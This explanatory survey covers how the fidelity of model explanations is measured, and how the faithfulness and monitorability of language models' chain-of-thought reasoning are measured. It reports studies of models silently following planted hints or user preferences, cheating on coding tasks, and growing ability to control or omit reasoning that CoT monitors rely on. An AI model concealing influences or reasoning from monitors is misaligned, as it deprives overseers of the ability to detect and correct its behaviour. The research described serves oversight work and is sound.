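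The attribution method also affects how unstable a model looks. Caraker and colleagues tested one set of boosted-tree models and found that 41% of feature pairs were unstable with TreeSHAP, compared with 91% with permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the effect. A bank's chart could therefore become much noisier after a switch of methods, even if its model hadn't changed.

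### What randomisation tests rule out

One way to reject a bad explainer is to destroy what the model has learned and see whether the explanations stay the same. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two such tests on methods that highlight parts of an image. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In the second, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared the explanations with those for normally trained networks.

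Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, and their maps hardly changed in the test with random weights. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. A method that fails like this can't be used to debug a model, since it would give much the same picture for a broken one. Passing shows only that the explanation depends somehow on the model, not that it is accurate.

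Adebayo and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients, another common attribution method, by randomising a model's top layers. The correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to about zero. When they ignored the signs, the two rankings still looked similar, because the structure of the image dominated both. A dashboard that tracks averages of absolute scores could similarly make a badly damaged model look almost normal.

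*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome of randomisation tests depends on the data. Guided Backpropagation also passed when the images were designed so that different tasks required different objects. An operator should therefore run a randomisation test on its own model and data. This takes little effort and can show whether the monitoring system would detect a scrambled model.

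### What the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues rules out

People often read a positive attribution for income as a sign that a higher income would raise the prediction. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this inference is unsafe for a broad class of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

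- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the background.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution is the same as it would be for its own function alone.

Completeness here has nothing to do with ranking every pair of features.

A model whose only feature is income shows the difficulty. Income's Shapley value is the prediction minus the average prediction, for example 25% − 10% = 15 points. Two models that both predict 25% for this applicant and 10% on average therefore give the same attribution, but if the applicant earned slightly more, one might predict a lower risk and the other a higher risk. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, some model has both, because changing the model far from the applicant can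 produce the required attribution.

The result applies to any test that uses only the attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has near an input. In the worst case over all the models that fit each behaviour, the test's true-positive rate can't exceed its false-positive rate, so it does no better than random guessing. The proof assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include simple piecewise-linear functions, which is true of most neural networks, and that the background includes cases outside the neighbourhood of the input.

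The theorem concerns worst cases, but experiments gave similar results. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of several real datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output depended locally on the feature. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. Simpler methods such as gradients and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but not on images.

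Despite the theorem, SHAP values still correctly describe average contributions relative to the background, and they are reliable guides to behaviour in special cases such as linear models. A bank can also use them as an alarm, because if the explainer is exact and the applicant and background stay the same, a different attribution must mean that the model has changed. But the bank can't infer from the attribution how the model would treat a slightly higher income. For that, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly, which here means changing the income and looking at the new prediction.

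### Fidelity tests that replace the top features

Direct queries are also the basis of the most practical fidelity tests, which replace the top-ranked features and record how far the output moves. Ozechi calculates the size of the effect as

relative score change = |score(x′) − score(x)| / |score(x) + ε|

where x is the original case, x′ is the case after the replacement, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a fraud score falls from 0.50 to 0.48, the relative change is 0.04.

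The main objection is that x′ may not resemble any real case. When features are correlated, x′ may even be impossible, such as an applicant whose annual income does not match their monthly salary. SHAP and LIME have the same weakness, because they also combine values that may not belong together. The problem may be particularly serious for an anomaly detector, which is meant to react to strange inputs. Because the formula uses absolute values, a replacement that made a transaction look *more* suspicious would also count as evidence of fidelity.

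*Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) mentions one response, a benchmark called ROAR. It also removes the top-ranked features from the training data and retrains the model, so that the altered inputs are no longer unfamiliar. But this tests the new model instead of the one in use. Comparing against randomly chosen features is a safeguard that takes less computation. Ozechi found a 24-fold advantage for the single top-ranked feature, and it was still 12-fold when he replaced 20 features. Unfamiliar inputs alone are therefore unlikely to explain the result, although replacing top-ranked features might also produce stranger combinations than replacing random ones.

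### Ozechi's study of fidelity over time

Ozechi published the most direct attempt to track fidelity in October 2026. He sorted a public dataset of card transactions by time, trained a fraud detector on the first 60%, and divided the rest into four windows of 59,054 transactions each. The detector was an Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random and treats a transaction as suspicious if a few splits separate it from the others. The explainer, ExIFFI, uses those splits to score the features. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had a significantly different distribution in the later windows, but he found no change when he tested the relation between the features and fraud.

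He also trained a new detector on each window and measured the fidelity of every detector's explanations in all four windows. The table gives the average relative score change after he replaced the top five features.

| Training data | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 60% | 0.0349 | 0.0337 | 0.0327 | 0.0317 | −9.1% |
| Window 1 | 0.0328 | 0.0308 | 0.0306 | 0.0293 | −10.7% |
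| Window 2 | 0.0335 | 0.0290 | 0.0308 | 0.0304 | −9.2% |
| Window 3 | 0.0314 | 0.0286 | 0.0295 | 0.0303 | −3.5% |
| Window 4 | 0.0306 | 0.0290 | 0.0290 | 0.0289 | −5.6% |

The original detector's fidelity fell in every window, although its ranking of features stayed similar. Ozechi concludes that drift reduces fidelity and that a stable ranking can hide the loss.

The other rows suggest that the transactions in window 1 may respond more to having five features replaced, whichever detector scores them. The detector trained on window 4 had its highest score in window 1 and its lowest in window 4. If explanations became less accurate as the data moved away from what the detector had learned, its score should have been highest in window 4.

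Fidelity may also have fallen partly because importance spread over more features. The top five held about 18% of the original detector's total importance in window 1 and about 17% in window 4, a relative fall of roughly 6%. Ozechi rounded both percentages, so the true relative fall could be anywhere from nothing to 11%, and it might account for all of the lost fidelity or none of it.

A fall in the raw score therefore doesn't by itself show that explanations have become worse. The original detector didn't change, so its lower scores must come from different transactions. Those transactions may be harder to explain, or the detector's output on them may depend less on any five features. An operator could tell which by searching a sample of cases for the five features with the largest effect. If that largest effect also fell by 9%, the explanations would be as good as before.

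Ozechi's results on outdated explanations are easier to interpret. He replaced the features that the original detector's explanations ranked highest, then scored the transactions with detectors retrained on all the data up to each window. The old explanations had 75%, 72%, 77% and 72% of the effect of fresh ones in the four windows. He tested both kinds on the same transactions with the same detector, so a change in the inputs can't account for the gap. The gap also didn't widen over time. Updating the model seems to have reduced the old explanations' fidelity by a roughly fixed amount, which the operator can avoid by generating new explanations after each update. The old ones still had about 14 to 16 times the effect of random features.

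The study covers only one dataset, detector and explainer. It also doesn't show a loss of fidelity that ordinary performance monitoring would miss, because the original detector's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of fraud it caught, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over the same period.

### Comparing model versions and training epochs

Since an update can change both the model and the inputs, it helps to hold one of them fixed. Hemmat and Fatemi run the old model A and the new model B on the same cases and subtract their attributions:

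Δφ(x) = φ_B(x) − φ_A(x)

Each attribution is the drop in score when one feature is set to a typical value. The first measure counts how many of the top ten features the two models share. The second is a correlation that shows whether attributions change most in the cases where the output changes most, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The third is the gap between the sum of the attribution changes and the actual change in output.

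Hemmat and Fatemi tested 45 updates across five types of model and three small datasets. Cosmetic changes, such as a different search algorithm that finds the same nearest neighbours, left the top ten features identical. A fundamental change to one model's decision rule gave a correlation of 0.998 between changes in attributions and changes in outputs. When a digit-recognition model began to consult ten similar examples instead of five, the attributions changed greatly but the correlation was only 0.28. They suggest investigating an update if attributions change substantially and the correlation is below 0.2, though they caution that their thresholds are not universal.

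A high correlation doesn't show that the attributions changed for the right features, because the measure uses only the total size of the change. The tests also used a fixed random seed, so they don't show how far attributions move when the same model is retrained with a new seed. On the same breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues found that changing only the seed made the order of many feature pairs unstable. Anyone who adopts Delta-Audit should first run it on several models that differ only in their seeds.

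*Reasoning Stabilization Point* (Dhayalkar, 2026) applies a similar comparison within one training run. Dhayalkar fine-tuned small language models for five epochs, or passes through the training data, and calculated attributions for the words in the same 500 examples after each epoch. Drift is 1 minus the rank correlation between an epoch's attributions and the previous epoch's, averaged over the examples. The stabilization point is the earliest epoch at which the average drift over that epoch and the next is no higher than the run's median drift. It was epoch 3 in every run.

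This regularity is less impressive than it looks, because the rule selects epoch 3 whenever drift falls steadily over five epochs. Five epochs give four drift values, and their median is the average of the middle two, which are those for epochs 3 and 4 if drift falls steadily. Drift values of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87 would give the same result, even though the attributions were still changing almost completely. The full drift curve is more informative than the selected epoch.

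Stable attributions can also reflect reliance on a shortcut. In another experiment, Dhayalkar added a marker that revealed the answer to 80% of the training examples. The marker's share of attribution peaked near epoch 3, the supposed point of stability, while accuracy on examples without the marker was still 84 to 90%. The attributions were useful here because he knew which word to watch.

*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) instead holds the model fixed while the inputs change. The method divides a shift in the average prediction among changes in the make-up of the data, such as a smaller share of employed applicants who earn under $50,000. In one test, a model's average predicted rate of malignant tumours fell by 25 percentage points between two groups of patients, and the method accounted for all but 0.4% of the fall. A bank could use both kinds of comparison to find out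 whether its applicants or its model had changed. Neither tests whether the attributions are accurate, so the bank would still have to repeat the replacement test for each new version.

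## How the faithfulness of written reasoning is scored

Fidelity tests for attributions change the input and measure how much the output changes. The most common test for a chain of thought (CoT) also changes the input, but a judge then checks whether the reasoning mentions the change. The judge is usually another language model, and switching judges can change the score more than switching to a new version of the tested model would.

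### The planted-hint test

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer and whose weights anyone can download. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
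3. Keep the case only if the answer has switched to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the CoT acknowledges the hint.

The score covers only the cases that survive step 3:

faithfulness rate = switched cases in which the CoT acknowledges the hint / all switched cases

If a hint switches 200 answers out of 500 and the CoT acknowledges it in 150 of those, the rate is 75%.

The rate leaves out how often the model follows hints in the first place. Suppose model A follows half of all hints and acknowledges 80% of those it follows, while model B follows 5% and acknowledges 20%. A's faithfulness rate is four times as high, but A silently follows a hint in 10% of all hinted cases and B in only 4%. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, therefore also report this second number:

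unverbalized adoption = share of hints followed × (1 − faithfulness rate)

The hints indicate what the user would like to hear, for example by revealing a liberal or conservative outlook. The chain of thought counts as faithful only if it records a decision to tailor the answer. When the hint came from a tool, such as a search of the user's emails, two OLMo models rarely recorded this decision. They also rarely followed the hint, so few of their answers were tailored without the chain of thought recording it.

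The rate also assumes that the hint caused the switch. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested that assumption by asking Claude Sonnet 3.7 the same 198 science questions twice without any hint. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If the second prompt had contained a hint to the right answer, those 16 cases would have counted as switches, and as unfaithful ones if the CoT didn't mention the hint.

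This effect can be large. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested thirty models in 2026, and all of them acknowledged correct hints less often than incorrect ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap fell to 19 points after the researchers dropped the questions that a model sometimes got right unaided. Young's hints all point to wrong options, which makes it less common for a model to switch to the hinted answer by luck but doesn't rule it out.

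### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. According to Young, they biased the prompts, for instance by including worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

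Young's 12 models scored between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). One of them, DeepSeek-R1, scored 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure for the same model. Young suggests that the difference may be due to his more explicit hints, the broader standard his judge applied, and possible updates to the model by its provider. The two figures therefore don't show that DeepSeek-R1 became more faithful.

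Changing the kind of hint can also change which models appear faithful. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, came second in Young's test with 84.9%, but in Gema and colleagues' test it often followed the user's preferences and seldom recorded a decision to do so.

Anthropic had reported that hint tests were unworkable on recent commercial models because the models no longer followed the hints. Redwood Research found that these models still follow hints, though they follow wrong ones less often than older models do. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 acknowledged hints fairly often, but the GPT-5.6 models rarely did, even though they followed wrong hints more often than most models did. OpenAI, Google and, for its newest models, Anthropic show users only a summary of the reasoning, so a low score may mean that the summary left out a mention of the hint. An operator therefore can't plot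 scores based on summaries on the same chart as scores from a full CoT.

### What happens when the judge changes

Anthropic published a faithfulness score of 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Redwood Research could not reproduce it with a current judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which gave a much higher score. An older judge, Claude 3 Opus, gave the same transcripts a score close to 39%.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, studied this problem systematically. He took the 10,276 cases from his hint test in which a model had switched to the hinted answer, and classified every one of them in three ways:

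- **Keywords:** 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". A match counts as faithful.
- **Keywords and panel:** the same patterns, followed by a majority vote of three language models on every case without a match.
- **Claude Sonnet 4:** a single language model, which decides whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

The faithfulness rates were 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. The keyword figure is the least certain, because Young's breakdowns of it conflict. Weighted by the number of cases, his keyword rates average about 74% across the 12 models but about 82% across the five kinds of hint. The other two figures are consistent throughout, and the table compares them.

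| Hint | Cases | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Answer key from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Answer that the automated grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
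| All hints | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% | 0.28 |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two methods agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept its overall rate but assigned its verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the professor hint, the methods agreed on 56.5% of cases. But one method called 97.3% of cases faithful and the other 53.9%, so random verdicts would agree on 0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461, or about 53.7%. Kappa is therefore 0.06, barely better than chance.

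The disagreement is almost entirely in one direction. For the professor hint, the keyword-and-panel method counted 883 cases as faithful that Sonnet counted as unfaithful, and the reverse happened twice. Young attributes this to different standards. Suppose a CoT mentions that the professor suggested B, then works through the chemistry and also arrives at B. The keyword method counts the case as faithful because the CoT mentions the hint, while Sonnet counts it as unfaithful because the hint plays no part in the stated argument.

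Young considers both readings defensible, and he had no human labels to decide between them. The stricter reading seems closer to faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it. In each of these cases, the model had given a different answer before the hint was added, so a CoT that presents the new answer as the result of independent analysis is probably misleading.

The choice of method also changes which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models when scored by keywords and panel (98.9%) but seventh when scored by Sonnet (68.3%). OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.67.

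If a team scored one release with keywords and panel and the next with Sonnet, the score across these models would fall 13 percentage points, from 82.6% to 69.7%, even if no model had changed. Adding 13 points to every new score wouldn't correct this, because the switch would lower Qwen3.5-27B's score by 30.6 points and raise OLMo-3.1-32B's by 9.1.

Even with a fixed judge, the overall acknowledgement rate can fall when a model improves. Suppose the next versions of these models stopped following hints from unauthorised access and otherwise behaved as before. Those hints have the highest acknowledgement rate in Sonnet's column, so without them the overall rate would drop from 69.7% to 65.2%, but the number of silently followed hints would fall from 3,115 to 2,448. Charting each kind of hint separately would avoid this confusion.

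The team also has to settle on which text the judge reads. In a rough keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Comparing the judge with human labels helps, but a high overall agreement rate can be misleading. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used a judge that agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. Only 36% of the CoTs it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it identified only 31% of the CoTs that mentioned it. Because most of the CoTs never mentioned the hint, a judge that always answered "no" could also have had a high agreement rate.

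### Truncating and corrupting the reasoning

Another family of tests changes the CoT itself and watches the answer, so nobody has to interpret the text. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran four such tests on a language model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions:

- **Truncation:** cut the CoT off after each sentence and ask for the answer. If the answer is already the final one, the remaining sentences made no difference.
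- **Added mistakes:** insert an error into one sentence, let the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes.
- **Filler:** replace the CoT with rows of dots. If accuracy stayed high, the model would be benefiting from extra computation and not from the written steps.
- **Paraphrase:** reword the CoT. If accuracy fell, the exact wording might be carrying hidden information.

Filler text did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing the reasoning barely reduced it, so neither extra computation nor a hidden code seems to explain why reasoning helped this model. The effects of truncating the reasoning or adding mistakes to it varied widely between question sets. The full CoT changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

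These tests measure how much the answer depends on the CoT, and that dependence can fall because a model has become more capable. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, dependence was also lower when the sums were easier. A model that can already produce the answer without written reasoning depends little on it. The title of *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a later re-test of this measure, refers to this problem. An operator who ran the truncation test on the same questions for several years could therefore see the score fall with each stronger model, even if the reasoning was no less honest.

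Even if the answer depends on the CoT, the CoT may not be honest. A hint might lead a model to write a false but persuasive argument, which might then lead it to the hinted answer. Removing the CoT would change the answer, so the model would pass the truncation test but fail the hint test.

### Measuring information flow

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, try to cover both problems without planting a hint or using a judge. Write P for the prompt, C for the CoT and A for the answer. In faithful reasoning, everything in the prompt that affects the answer should pass through the CoT. This gives three requirements:

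- **Sufficiency:** the CoT contains enough information to determine the answer. The measure is H(A | C), the uncertainty (entropy) that a separate reference model has about the answer after reading only the CoT. Lower is better.
- **Completeness:** once the CoT is known, the prompt adds almost nothing. A hint that sways the answer but never appears in the CoT violates this.
- **Necessity:** the model actually uses the CoT, so a different CoT would lead to a different answer.

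They measure completeness and necessity in two ways. The first uses attention masks, which stop the model from looking at part of the text while it produces the answer:

KL-DE = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C)) and KL-Nec = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives B a probability of 90% when neither the prompt nor the CoT is masked. If that probability falls to 85% with the prompt masked, KL-DE is about 0.01, and the CoT accounts for almost all of the model's confidence. If it falls to 30%, KL-DE is about 0.79, which means that something in the prompt favours B and the CoT doesn't convey it. KL-Nec is calculated the same way but with the CoT masked, and a large value is good.

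The second way uses gradients, which measure how strongly a tiny change to each token would affect the answer. Grad-DE is the prompt's share of the total sensitivity, and Grad-Nec is the CoT's share.

To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models judged that Qwen3-8B's CoT acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases, against 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on entropy and both gradient measures, but KL-Nec favoured DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B by a clear and statistically significant margin. Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec is biased and unreliable on its own. One possible reason is that the hint in the prompt is often enough to produce the answer, so removing even a faithful CoT changes little.

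When a model was almost certain of its answer, as trained models often are, KL-DE varied with the degree of certainty and didn't cleanly track the model's reliance on shortcuts. Jia and colleagues therefore prefer the gradient measures, which were steadier but require access to the model's weights.

This validation is weak evidence for using the measure as a long-term metric. It covered only two models, so a measure that ranked them at random would be right half the time. It also used language-model judges as the standard of comparison, and their verdicts may depend on the choice of judge, as Young's did. Because Grad-Nec adds up sensitivity over every token in the CoT, a new release could also score higher just by writing longer reasoning.

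### Whether an omitted hint matters

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test counts incomplete CoTs as unfaithful. A short text can't describe everything that happens inside a network, so a CoT may leave out the hint and still describe real steps towards the answer. They took CoTs that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. For one small model and one type of hint, this changed the answer in 60% of cases, so in those cases the answer had depended on the CoT.

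They also separated two ways a hint can affect the answer. The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when they add the hint to the prompt but keep the original CoT. The indirect effect is the change when they keep the original prompt but insert the CoT that the model wrote after seeing the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models they tested. This shows that the hint changed the reasoning and the reasoning changed the answer, so the CoT did more than justify the answer afterwards. But the CoTs never mentioned the professor, so a reader wouldn't learn about the hint from them.

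Their third argument is that a model is more likely to mention the hint at least once if it makes more attempts. When one model answered each question 16 times, the chance that at least one CoT mentioned the professor was close to 90%. But if every attempt had the same chance of a mention, 13% per attempt would be enough to produce that figure, and a monitor usually sees only one attempt. For hints in metadata or visual markers, extra attempts hardly raised the small models' chance of a mention.

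METR objects that a model can take in "the answer is C" without writing anything down, so there is no particular reason to expect the CoT to mention it. But many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers, such as planning sabotage, probably require written reasoning. METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. Decoding the harder ones required doing a calculation or solving a puzzle, and the models couldn't use them without a CoT. In 21,272 runs with these harder clues, METR found only three in which the CoT plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for decoding it.

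METR also built a detector, a language model that read the problem, the CoT and the answer but not the clue. It correctly classified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2% of those that hadn't. It still detected about 99% of clue use when the clue was trivial and the CoT often didn't mention it. Professional testers spent 119 hours trying to write prompts that would make the models hide their use of clues from the detector, but they didn't succeed.

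The detector's task was easier than real monitoring, however. The runs with clues used problems that the model couldn't solve without them, while the runs without clues used problems that it could solve. A CoT that fails to solve a problem and then produces the right number is suspicious whether or not it mentions the clue. METR acknowledges this and adds that its tests don't show that the models are unable to hide their reasoning.

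The main reply to METR is that omissions matter most when a model has something to hide, because the operator then depends on the CoT to reveal what the answer doesn't. A harmful influence may also be too simple to need written reasoning. METR's own examples include flattery and considering whether a job applicant belongs to a protected group. A bank that used a language model to assess loans would face the same problem, since an applicant's ethnicity could lower their rating without any written reasoning about it.

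Experiments so far suggest that models can leave an influence out of their written reasoning without deliberately concealing it. In Young's test, models acknowledged hints from unauthorised access most often and hints about their own earlier answers least often, the opposite of what one would expect if they were hiding misconduct. Duzan (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, gave models the same nudge either with direct instructions to follow and conceal it or as a casual aside. In two of four settings, a monitor detected the casual version 41 to 46 percentage points less often. Ordinary additions to the system prompt, of the kind a developer might use to reduce bias, lowered detection to as little as 5%, though the nudge still influenced the models.

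Gema and colleagues also found that their monitor did worse in conditions where models more often followed a user's preference without saying so (a correlation of −0.54). The monitor scored how far each answer had been tailored to the user's preferences, and its AUC was only 0.71 to 0.73. When the preference appeared in the user's message, giving the monitor the CoT as well as the answer raised the AUC by 0.01 to 0.02. When the preference came from a tool, adding the CoT made no detectable difference.

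## Tracking how readable models' reasoning is from one release to the next

METR's detector could usually detect that a model had used a clue even when the CoT didn't mention it. The planted-hint test would count such CoTs as unfaithful, but an observer could still learn from them what the model had done. Several AI developers and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) now track whether observers can do this, a property called monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as the degree to which people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

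The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) argues that most practical purposes don't require establishing faithfulness. Any view of a model is partial, whether of its text, activations or actions. The view only needs to let an observer identify particular aspects of the model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm.

This makes scoring easier, because a grader can often check whether an agent deleted a file or cheated on a coding test. But monitorability depends on the monitor and what it is looking for, as well as on the CoT. The CoT of a bank's loan agent might reliably reveal that the agent obeyed instructions hidden in an applicant's documents, but reveal nothing about whether the applicant's ethnicity affected the rating. A monitorable CoT can also be a poor explanation. If a model wrote the same false excuse every time it cheated, a monitor could use the excuse to detect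 the cheating.

### The 2025 request to measure and report

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI, gave two reasons why models' chains of thought (CoTs) might be monitorable. Some tasks are too hard for a model to complete without written reasoning, which they call necessity. Models also often write down their reasoning even when they don't have to, which they call propensity.

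The argument from necessity rests on the design of the transformer, which nearly all leading language models use. A transformer produces each token (a word or part of a word) by passing information through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can reach the early layers again only if the model writes it as a token. The model must therefore write out some of the steps in any calculation that needs more successive steps than the layers allow. In principle, it could write those steps in a private code, but training on human text gives it a strong habit of using words as people do. Propensity offers less protection, since a model might lose the habit if training rewarded short reasoning or if it learned that someone was reading its reasoning.

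Korbak and colleagues objected that existing faithfulness tests mostly use simple questions and don't separate necessity from propensity. A model that mentions a hint out of habit can get the same score as one that has to write it down, but only the first could easily stop mentioning it. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to test directly whether monitors catch misbehaviour, as well as the properties that monitoring depends on, such as how much a model can work out without writing out its reasoning.

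They also wanted developers to publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, and to consider them in training and release decisions. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might release an earlier version. They did not say what score would be good enough. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly asked for published scores in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, although its proposed tests still included faithfulness.

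### Scoring monitorability directly

In OpenAI's tests, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The tests are of three types:

- **Intervention:** OpenAI changes something in the task, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer.
- **Process:** the task has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
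- **Outcome:** the monitor has to predict a property of the result that a grader can check, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

The score, g-mean², is in its basic form the true-positive rate multiplied by the true-negative rate. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest runs scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.25. Unlike AUC, g-mean² depends on the monitor's operating point, so it can change because the monitor flags runs more readily, even if the monitored model is the same.

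OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that, in general, longer CoTs are easier to monitor, and monitors that read the CoT do far better than those that see only actions and final outputs. In April 2026, OpenAI released most of the datasets and the scoring code. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) also introduced a filter that makes the intervention scores less sensitive to noise, but anyone who wants a continuous series would have to recalculate the older scores with the same filter.

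### Two indirect indicators

Direct tests cover only the misbehaviour that someone thought to test for, so researchers also track two abilities that could let a model avoid monitoring in general.

The first is how hard a problem the model can solve without writing any reasoning (its no-CoT capability). AISI measures this with competition mathematics and expresses it as a time horizon, which is roughly how long a strong student would need for problems that the model solves half the time. The necessity argument implies that if a model can manage only four minutes' worth of human thought without writing, a plan that takes half an hour to work out should leave traces in the CoT. As the horizon grows, fewer plans have to leave such traces. The mathematics horizon is only a rough guide to sabotage, however, because a model may be much better at algebra than at planning when it doesn't write out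 its reasoning.

The second is CoT controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about what its CoT should contain or leave out. OpenAI's test suite, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction such as "use only lowercase letters" or "avoid these keywords", and the score is the share of CoTs that comply. A model with a low score probably also can't keep a harmful plan out of its CoT.

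Both indicators measure abilities, not tendencies. A model might be able to control its CoT perfectly and still write honestly. Low scores don't guarantee that the CoT is complete, since a model can leave something out because it doesn't need to write it, as many models did with planted hints.

### March 2026: low controllability

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) reported the first results. Thirteen models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They usually interpreted the instruction correctly and often wrote in the CoT that they were breaking it, but continued to do so. Telling the models they were being monitored raised the scores only slightly. An automated search for better prompts helped on the instructions used in the search, but much less on new ones.

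Larger models had somewhat more control. Control fell with longer reasoning and with reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. In one small OLMo model, controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during this stage.

OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. It said it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low, and it committed to reporting them in future system cards, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its conclusion was reasonable for the models tested, but it held for only about six months.

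### September 2026: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. The table compares Astra with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI ran the second and third tests, and OpenAI ran the others.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CoT instructions followed, in CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
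| CoT instructions followed, AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| No-CoT time horizon in mathematics | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Attacks on a planted target outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |

The rise in controllability is real, but September's 60.9% shouldn't be charted against March's highest score of 15.4%, because the two are different measures. The September figure covers only CoTs within one range of lengths, since long CoTs are harder to control and Astra tends to write shorter ones. Within that range, GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 1.7%, and controllability had already risen more than ninefold with GPT-5.6 Sol, before Astra. Even matching by length may not make the comparison fair, because if Astra is terser, the questions on which it writes 1,000 tokens may be harder than those on which Sol does.

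One of OpenAI's examples shows how the two indicators can combine. OpenAI asked each model a factual question and told it to think about anything else in its CoT. The older models discussed the instruction and then named a likely answer anyway. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. The question needed little reasoning, though, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. In a test with math problems hard enough to require a CoT, a monitor with access to both Astra's reasoning and its actions detected its secret work every time.

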